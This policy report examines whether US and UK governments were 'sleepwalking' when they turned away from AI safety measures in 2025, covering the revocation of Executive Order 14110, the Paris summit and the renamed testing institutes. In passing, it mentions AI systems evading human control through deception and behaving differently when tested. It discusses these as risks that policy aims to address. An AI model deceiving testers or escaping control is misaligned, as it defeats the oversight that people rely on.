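# The 2025 turn away from AI safety policy, and whether governments were sleepwalking again

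## What governments did about AI risk in 2023 and undid in 2025

In 2023 the United States and the United Kingdom treated catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) as a government responsibility. They worried that people would use the most capable models to make biological weapons or mount large cyberattacks, and, more speculatively, that people might lose control of the models. Between January and June 2025 both countries changed course. A new American president revoked the main US order on AI safety, both governments declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and both removed "safety" from the names of the institutes they had founded to test AI models. This report examines whether the two governments were sleepwalking again.

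Here, a government sleepwalks when it moves toward a foreseeable disaster without noticing it or without acting on it. It may miss the danger because nobody with power is looking, or see it and do nothing because officials are busy, deadlocked or waiting for somebody else to move. In ordinary use, the word also covers a government that knowingly accepts a danger for the sake of something it wants more. That does not count as sleepwalking here, however bad the decision. A government that has made such a choice will usually have given reasons for it, which leave a record. The distinction also guards against what Stefan Schubert in 2016 called sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster they can see coming.

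In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. That same week the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China and the US, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. The US and Britain also each founded an AI safety institute. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. According to *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025), the Biden administration meant it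 to ensure that leading models did not pose excessive risks to society.

### What the 2023 order required

An executive order instructs federal agencies, but a president needs a statute to impose requirements on private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence. Lawyers at Covington & Burling (2024) described the result as a mandatory survey of an industrial base, which fairly conveys how modest the mechanism was.

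Section 4.2 of President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The definition therefore included loss of control as well as more familiar kinds of misuse. A model met the definition even if the company sold it with safeguards.

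Such a company had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), how it protected the training and the weights from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, companies had to hand over the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

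Nobody can tell in advance which models will turn out dangerous, so the order used computing power as a proxy for danger. Until Commerce produced a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster counted if its machines shared one data centre and a fast network and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Running at full capacity, a cluster at that limit would reach the 10^26 threshold for models in 10^6 seconds, or between eleven and twelve days.

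Section 4.2 required companies to report information but did not give the government power to stop a training run or a release. A company that reported an alarming test result could have put the model on sale the next day. Reporting had still not become routine by the time Biden left office. Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified, and in September 2024 its export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a standing rule in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Companies above the thresholds would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The order had also called for a rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreigners who rented their machines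 to train large models. The Biden administration proposed both rules but finished neither, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*.

Most of the rest of the order's safety and security section assigned work to federal agencies. NIST was to write guidelines on secure development and red-teaming, with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards. The Energy Department was to build tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure were to assess the risks AI might pose to it. This work could influence what companies did, but it placed no duty on them.

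### The revocation

Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025) lists it fifty-ninth among 78 items. The preamble criticises diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI.

Trump's revocation of the order is hard to describe as an oversight, because his party had promised it well beforehand and given a reason specific to AI policy. The 2024 Republican platform said the order hindered innovation, TechCentral reported. That does not show that anyone in the new administration had weighed the dangers listed in the definition of a dual-use model.

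Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set a replacement policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). It told Trump's advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order and identify anything that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions and, until they could do so, grant any exemptions the existing rules allowed. The advisers had 180 days to write an AI action plan. The text of Order 14179 refers to Order 14110 as already revoked, although the newer order is often credited with revoking it.

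The instruction to collect reports from developers and cluster owners ended at once, and the two unfinished rules stalled under a general freeze on new regulations. The practical loss was smaller than the headlines suggested, since developers had never had to file the quarterly reports. But the government gave up a channel it had only begun to use, and with it the prospect of learning routinely, before release, what the largest training runs were producing. Congress had made little headway on AI legislation, as Bloomberg Government observed in *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset*, so the reporting duty rested on one president's order and ended when the next president revoked it. The Defense Production Act itself remained in force.

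A good deal of Biden's AI policy survived the revocation of his order. By the end of 2024, agencies had met their goals under the order except for a few tasks due in 2025, according to the Biden administration's account, cited in the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). Revoking the order did not automatically withdraw the guidance they had published, though the review under Order 14179 put it at risk. Two memoranda on how the government buys and uses AI stayed in force until the White House budget office replaced them in April 2025, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. Trump at first kept two orders that Biden had signed in January 2025, one on data centres and one on cybersecurity. The national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, on which the cloud rule was based, also continued, as Trump told Congress that March in the White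 House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The AI Safety Institute kept working under its old name for another four months. Some of the revoked order's tasks closely resemble tasks in an order that Trump signed in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### The Paris declaration

The AI Action Summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, following the Bletchley summit and a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text of its declaration only weakly supports the view that refusing to sign meant rejecting what Bletchley had stood for, though people tended to read a refusal that way because the Paris summit was Bletchley's successor.

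The signatories, 58 states together with the European Union and the African Union Commission, set out six priorities in the declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025): wider access to AI; AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; environmental sustainability; and international coordination. They announced a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory of AI's energy use and a network of observatories for its effects on jobs. In one short paragraph on safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and risks to "information integrity". They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or the testing of models.

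Signing the statement did not require a government to do anything about catastrophic risk, and a government concerned mainly with that risk could have found the text inadequate. The statement had no legal force, and the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) treated it as a non-binding instrument. The refusals to sign changed no law and stopped no programme. The two governments gave different reasons for refusing, and those reasons are better evidence than the missing signatures.

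The closest the United States came to an explanation was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. According to the transcript published as Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that AI promises a new industrial revolution and that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He said the firms that ask most insistently for safety rules are very often those that already lead the market, so politicians should ask whom such rules would benefit. He also objected to European rules that police misinformation online, and accused governments, businesses and nonprofits of pushing social agendas through AI, citing image generators that drew George Washington as black. The future, he said, would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

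Vance had a point that incumbents sometimes welcome regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford, but their motives do not show whether the danger is real. He offered no argument about engineered pathogens or AI systems escaping human control. He did address the danger of hostile states acquiring powerful AI, and he promised to block them. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) also quotes him conceding that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". So he knew of the safety case and spoke against giving it priority, but it is much less clear how far he had considered the catastrophic risks.

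Britain's objection was nearly the opposite. A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but thought it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on the "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following the US, and Britain signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

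Not everyone believed this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. A trade body for British AI firms cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it would help the firms keep working with American partners. Britain was also trying to stay on good terms with Trump while he imposed tariffs on steel, which may well have played a part. Still, the stated objection accurately describes the declaration, which says little about national security, and it fits what the British government did three days later.

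### Two new names

On 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed concerns about the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

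Those statements are a little inconsistent, because they announce the end of work that was supposedly never being done. In a written statement, recorded as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle answered that the new name better described what the team had always put first, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. The trade paper Computing, in *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, took the change to mean that the institute would stop working on bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" and focus on cybersecurity and crime. Kyle's letter to the chair of the Commons science committee contradicts the claim about AI risks. In it, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that the full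 extent of these risks was unknown and that the country must not ignore them. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

The British institute therefore kept loss of control in its mission. The main thing it dropped was work on bias, which it explicitly disclaimed. It also gained closer ties to the Home Office and the defence establishment, which not everyone thought harmless. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's scientists as a turn toward military and security uses of systems that carry serious risks of their own. That is a reasonable worry about where the British institute was heading, but it is separate from the worry about sleepwalking.

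The American renaming came on 3 June and changed the mission more. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had for too long been a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre stayed inside NIST and would still make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate their models for dangers to national security, and help write guidelines. Lutnick added tasks that had more to do with rivalry: comparing American systems with those of adversaries, checking adversaries' systems for back doors and foreign influence, and representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology.

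Observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie seems right about testing models for help with weapons and hacking, since those tasks are on the list. But the centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and the word "demonstrable" supports Carvao's reading. A tester can show today whether a model helps a novice write malware, but nobody could show in June 2025 that a future model would escape its operators' control. A mission confined to demonstrable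 risks tends to leave that question until there is something to demonstrate. The phrase "such as" left room to take up loss of control sooner, but Lutnick did not name it, whereas Biden's order had included evading human control in its definition of a dangerous model and Kyle had told Parliament that he could not ignore the risk.

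## Three explanations of the 2025 turn

The record of early 2025 fits more than one explanation of what governments were doing. They may have stopped paying attention to a growing danger. They may have considered the danger and decided that economic growth and rivalry with China mattered more. Or they may have relaxed because nothing had gone badly wrong yet, in which case they would return to the subject once something did. One explanation could be right about Washington and another about London, and a government could be alert to AI-assisted hacking while neglecting loss of control over AI.

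### Governments stopped watching

People who take this view point to a gap between what models could do and what governments were ready for. The gap was already wide before the turn. In May 2024, with Biden's order in force, 25 researchers, including Bengio and Hinton, published a consensus paper in *Science*, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They welcomed what governments had started but wrote that their plans "fall critically short". They wanted requirements that take effect automatically when models reach set levels of capability, and that relax if progress slows. Developers would have to make a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a model's risks stay within acceptable limits. Outside auditors would have access from the start of development, and governments would prepare to license or halt the most capable systems. The researchers also warned against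 relying only on reports of voluntary or loosely specified tests shortly before release. Biden's order went little further than that, so by their standard the scheme the US gave up in January 2025 was already too weak.

Critics of the Paris summit argued that governments had little time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the company's statement *Paris AI Summit* that "time is short". He expected AI to resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. On the podcast Hard Fork, he predicted that when people looked back in 2026 and 2027, some of those at the conference would "look like fools" (transcribed in Reece, 2025). According to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*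 (2025), Yoshua Bengio also said the summit had missed its opportunity, because the major risks were close enough that leaders needed to take them much more seriously.

Amodei sells AI, which is a reason to trust his forecasts of its power somewhat less. He also listed keeping democracies in the lead before security risks, and the Trump administration used a similar concern to argue for fewer rules.

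The Paris summit's programme may be stronger evidence. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the organisers left any follow-up on those promises off the programme and hung banners in the main hall reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Asking companies whether they had kept their promises would have demanded very little of the participants. But the organisers were French, so their programme is weak evidence about London or Washington. The refusals to sign do not help this case either. Daniel Eth, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, thought the US should refuse because the text reportedly avoided weapons and loss of control.

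The economist Anthony Downs suggested how governments might lose interest in a problem they have not solved. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" in American public life. In the first, pre-problem stage, some experts are alarmed but the public has not noticed, as with AI before 2023. Then one or more dramatic events alarm the public and prompt what Downs called euphoric enthusiasm about solving the problem soon. Impressive new language models prompted both the alarm and the enthusiasm about AI, and governments responded with a summit, an executive order and two institutes.

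In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes from arrangements that benefit somebody, as smog comes from cars. Vance's warning that regulation could kill an industry fits this stage. Interest then declines gradually as people become discouraged, frightened or bored and turn to a newer issue. In Paris the newer issue was competition. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) recorded the French president, Emmanuel Macron, promising that Europe would "simplify" its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". The old issue ends up in what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest". Even then, he thought, it gets more attention than it did before the alarm, because the institutions founded at the peak almost always persist.

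Later evidence supports Downs about the institutions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) coded 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal bodies between 1933 and 1982. In the five policy areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare the decades before and after the peak, they found on average 66 percent more organisational activity afterwards. After a burst of new bodies, governments typically replaced them with others that worked on similar problems. The renamed AI institutes look like mild cases of this. But Peters and Hogwood also found that new political priorities can lead to replacements and cutbacks, so a new name does not show that anybody lost interest.

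Other parts of the cycle fit AI badly. Downs described a slow decline in public interest, whereas Trump had promised to end the order and did so on his first day in office. Downs also thought that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards, but AI models have become more capable since the alarm of 2023. He argued that the issues most likely to fade hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are no longer exciting. AI has powerful beneficiaries, and there were no victims of an AI catastrophe to keep the subject alive, but the technology is still exciting because it keeps producing surprises. The cycle explains the survival of the institutes better than the revocation of the order.

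This explanation is weakest where it infers from a widening gap that governments were not paying attention. A government can knowingly accept a widening gap, and both governments gave reasons for what they did. One reply is that people can have reasons for dropping a subject they have not studied. Vance talked about the burdens of regulation and whom it benefits, and he could have given much the same speech whatever the models could do.

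### Governments chose differently

If Vance and his colleagues understood the danger but put other things first, they may have made a serious mistake, but they were not sleepwalking. Two different arguments could justify that choice.

The administration's own argument is about incumbent companies and China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was White House "AI czar" until 2026 and remained co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology after that, expanded on Vance's point in Paris that established firms want regulation. Sacks described a "doomer industrial complex" pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic by name of fear-mongering, according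 to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*.

In June 2026, Sacks said that the US was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". He said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* that the US could therefore lose the race if it created an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a strong new model that July, he wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

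In sum, the argument is that one country's restraint adds little safety. If a Chinese company will release a comparable model half a year later whatever Washington does, an American rule delays the danger by a few months and may hand the lead to a government that Americans trust less. This is a serious case against making companies wait for a licence, but a poor one against the order that Trump revoked. Under that order, companies only had to file reports, mainly on very large training runs, so it can hardly have slowed the race or crushed small competitors. Sacks also made these remarks after the turn, so they are evidence that he held the view steadily, but not of what anyone weighed in January 2025.

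Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also oppose restrictions on powerful models, for reasons that do not depend on China. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly because companies had to build products and then reorganise work around them. Factory productivity rose little for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI during a similarly slow transition. Their essay was published in April 2025, too late to have influenced the revocation or the speech in Paris.

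They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and does enormous harm, a speculative risk. They mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the doubt. Nuclear war is different because more observation will not tell anyone whether it will happen.

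Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers cannot get round such uncertainty by multiplying the harm by its probability, because the probabilities have no foundation. Insurers can count past car accidents and poker players can calculate from the rules, but AI catastrophe has no comparable record or model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to be ready to change course and to build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, through early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger technical defences.

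This argument is better than the one about the race, but it supports the American turn less well than it first appears to. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as "a first-rate policy goal", and they think transparency helps whatever AI turns out to be. Astronomers resolved the doubt about YR4 by continuing to observe it. The revoked reporting duty was one of the US government's few ways to observe the largest AI training runs.

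Their claim that society adapts in time is also weaker for deliberate misuse than for jobs. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt the technology, so safety from misuse depends on whether defenders prepare. They call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming" and say they have yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. They blame decades of accumulated veto points and procedure. If they are right, the federal government adopted neither the restrictions they oppose nor the defences they recommend, and it was too deadlocked to build defences it had reason to want, which is closer to sleepwalking than to choosing.

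Still, ignorance alone cannot explain the change, because plenty of informed people outside government wanted less talk of catastrophe. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the declaration's move away from rhetoric about existential threats, although they thought the summit was a missed opportunity in other ways. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, regretted that the US and Britain had not signed the declaration, because their signatures would have "cemented the marginalization of speculative AI risks".

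The main objection is that a choice made without examining the evidence comes close to inattention, and demanding proof of harm can have the same effect. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of several members of Congress and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who opposed a state AI bill because nobody had yet observed the harms it aimed to prevent. If a government waits for proof but gives up ways of collecting it, it may never find out that it was wrong.

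Defenders of the turn can answer that governments always act on incomplete evidence, and that neither country stopped studying the risks altogether. This is a strong defense of Britain, which kept loss of control in its institute's mission. For the US, the defense holds on hacking and weapons, where officials kept a way to find out if they were wrong, but it is much weaker on loss of control.

### Attention returns when danger becomes visible

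On this account, the turn was a lull. Stefan Schubert made the general argument for this view in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He began with predictions that assumed people would do nothing. Marx expected the ruling classes to fail to prevent a revolution. Others predicted environmental disasters, resource shortages, and chaos when computer clocks reached 2000. Schubert thought that most or all of these could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

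He gave two causes for the bias. First, it is easier to extend a trend into the future than to work out how people will respond to it. Second, people confuse predictions of what will happen with warnings of what will happen unless somebody acts. This confusion can be useful. People expect a warning to prompt some action, so "disaster will follow if we do nothing" doesn't alarm them much, while a flat prediction of disaster may frighten them into preventing it. If they do prevent it, the prediction turns out to have been too gloomy.

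Schubert called the bias a *pro tanto* reason to worry less about existential risk, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. People who study these risks may already have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. He also warned against relaxing, because optimistic predictions can be self-defeating too.

Matthew Barnett applied the idea to AI in November 2023, in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*. He criticised "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" and offered Biden's new executive order as a clear sign that society would take the problem seriously. He expected regulation to become stricter as models became more capable, and gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the US would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. The order lasted less than fifteen months. This damages his evidence more than his forecast,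 which has years to run. Peter Wildeford made a similar, shorter-term prediction in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, soon after the summit. He wrote that the consensus about AI had been very different in each year since 2022, and that such sweeping changes "rarely last".

Schubert later added five conditions that make sleepwalking likelier, and AI meets all of them to some degree. One is that the catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react. Bengio and Hinton's group proposed automatic triggers because they feared sudden breakthroughs, while Barnett expects visible progress over years. People may also be unable to tell whether the catastrophe will happen, or to see it coming. Schubert's examples were the financial crisis and "possibly AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). This applies most to loss of control. Bengio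 and colleagues point out that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, and that advanced systems might behave differently when tested. Hacking is easier to judge, because testers can watch a model break into a computer. Even a danger that people can see may not get enough attention, especially from voters, to displace more immediate concerns. Schubert's example was climate change, but the same applied to AI in Paris, where the more immediate concern was growth.

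His remaining conditions concern the ability to act. Conflict or free-riding can paralyse countries that recognise a danger, as conflict did before the First World War. Sacks's argument about China nearly describes this condition, but he uses it as a reason not to regulate. The problem may also prove technically harder than people first thought, and Bengio and colleagues say they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems of controlling AI in time. Schubert's bias is therefore only a limited reason to worry less about AI. He suspected that people do not distinguish enough between situations where sleepwalking is plausible and those where it is not, and so sometimes underestimate it.

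One reader of Schubert's post objected that only a representative sample of predictions and warnings could establish the bias, that such a sample would be hard to gather, and that some disasters, arguably including climate change, had followed warnings anyway. Another listed cases in which people had wrongly trusted somebody to act. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War, and the Titanic's crew had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. Schubert replied that he had never denied that sleepwalking happens and had claimed only that it is less common than people think. That answers the list but not the objection about sampling, because his examples make the bias plausible without showing how common it is.

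A more technical objection applies even if everyone sees the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster harms both sides equally. Each side compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. The harm from a disaster appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so the decision stays the same even after a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes everyone more afraid. If one side thinks it is more likely than its rival to build the technology safely, the warning gives it a reason to go faster.

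The model allows for an exception, because a severe enough warning could lead regulators to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for harm. A government can do that within its own country, but no authority can do it for both the US and China, so the objection still applies to the race between them. Visible danger might therefore lead Washington to control American companies more tightly while doing nothing to slow that race.

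### What each explanation predicts

If governments had stopped watching, official interest after 2025 should stay low even as models improve, apart from the occasional bursts of attention that Downs described. The testing institutes would survive with little authority. When a dangerous capability appeared, officials would respond late, or make speeches and then turn to other issues. Lasting duties on developers, with staff and money to enforce them, would be strong evidence against this explanation.

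If the turn was a deliberate choice, we should expect policy to be steadier. Officials who share Sacks's view would keep resisting mandatory review even as the dangers became easier to see, and would change course only if one of their stated reasons no longer held, for example if China fell far behind. Officials who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be paying for defences and collecting reports of incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted in 2026 that policymakers would either invest heavily in resilience or "be forced to take extraordinary actions" that burden people more and work less well. Years without such investment, followed by sudden restrictions, would suggest that nobody in power had really chosen the policy Kapoor and Narayanan support.

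If attention follows visible danger, we would expect governments to act soon after seeing a demonstration of a danger they had ignored when it was only a forecast. They would do the most about hacking, which testers can demonstrate, and the least about loss of control. In Barnett's version, the rules would also become stricter and broader as models improve. An alarming demonstration that produced no response would be strong evidence against this explanation.

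Officials who had chosen carefully in 2025 could also change their minds on new evidence, so a return to government testing would not by itself show which explanation is right. It would help to know whether officials had been tracking the capability before it alarmed them, and whether they responded to any danger besides the one they had just seen. Downs's cycle would take longer to test, because a brief revival of interest and a lasting one look the same for the first few months.

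## Did attention to AI risk fade after 2023?

People who argue about the 2025 turn often say that attention faded, but they mean different things by it. They may mean that the public, the press and legislators worry or talk less about AI. They may also mean that a government has less capacity, with less money, fewer staff or poorer access to the models it wants to study, or that it has lost the legal power to make companies do anything. Attention, capacity and legal power moved in different directions between 2023 and 2026.

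### What the public thought

The most useful polls repeat a question in the same words. For Bentley University, Gallup asks US adults whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "more harm than good" fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, the year of the turn, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Among adults under 30, however, the share fell only from 30 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2024, then rose to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026.

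Other repeated questions show no such dip. The Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the summer of 2023, 52 percent of 11,201 adults were more concerned than excited, and in June 2025, 50 percent of 5,023 adults were. In December 2025 Fox News found 63 percent of registered voters extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier, a rise too large to attribute to sampling error. Wider use of AI has not reassured people either. The share of Americans who had used it to research a topic rose from 37 percent in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to 51 percent in March 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) also found that views of the technology had soured.

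Polls on the pace of development are harder to compare over time. A YouGov survey in August 2023, listed in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), found 72 percent in favour of slowing down. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 percent wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time. In the autumn of 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64 percent for "too fast", 27 percent for "about right" and 8 percent for "too slow". These numbers don't establish a decline, because the Axios poll split everyone between slow and quick, while the autumn 2026 poll also let people answer "about right". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported a poll, published by the newsletter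 Transformer in December 2026, which found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. That poll has no counterpart from 2023 because it asked about the winner of the 2028 election.

Public demand did not drive the Trump administration's turn away from AI safety policy in 2025. In a Gallup survey from that year, 80 percent of adults, including 79 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred faster development. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* put support for mandatory safety measures at 73 percent, but the question combined security standards with approval by a government board before release, so it is hard to know which part people supported. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked what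 would make people more comfortable with AI. The share who chose laws and regulation rose from 62 percent in their 2022–23 survey to 72 percent in late 2024.

Most of these questions are about AI in general, and respondents are often worried about jobs. Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. The poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported does touch on catastrophe. About 8 in 10 respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, though they could say so without having to give anything up for it.

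AI had little influence on how people voted in the midterm elections of November 2026, a tougher test of public concern. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reported that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan called AI "the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes. But when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Opponents of data centres also won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Earlier that year, Morgan Stanley analysts quoted in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) had called public pushback a "binding constraint", particularly on data centres. This opposition had political force, but a vote against a data centre is poor evidence of concern about engineered pathogens or loss of control. Concern about AI was broad and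 lasting, but most voters ranked it some way below other issues, which is one of the conditions under which Schubert thought sleepwalking more likely.

### What politicians talked about

Nobody seems to have published a good count of how often legislators or newspapers discuss AI risk. Stanford University's AI Index counted 21 percent more mentions of artificial intelligence in legislative proceedings across 75 countries in 2024 than in 2023, but it does not separate mentions of risks, such as cyberattacks, from mentions of investment, such as chip factories. Claims that the risks dropped out of debate after 2023 therefore rest mostly on impressions and on what happened at the summits.

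Attention to AI risk did fade at the summits. The first, at Bletchley, was almost entirely about safety. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, alongside subjects such as skills, inclusion and economic growth. The declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI and offered voluntary projects, including a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, but set no limits on frontier models. Nearly ninety countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and China.

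The two governments that refused to sign in Paris signed in New Delhi, although the second text required no more of them on catastrophic risk than the first. Their refusals and signatures are therefore both weak evidence of how concerned they were. The change in the agenda is better evidence, and it affected every country that attended.

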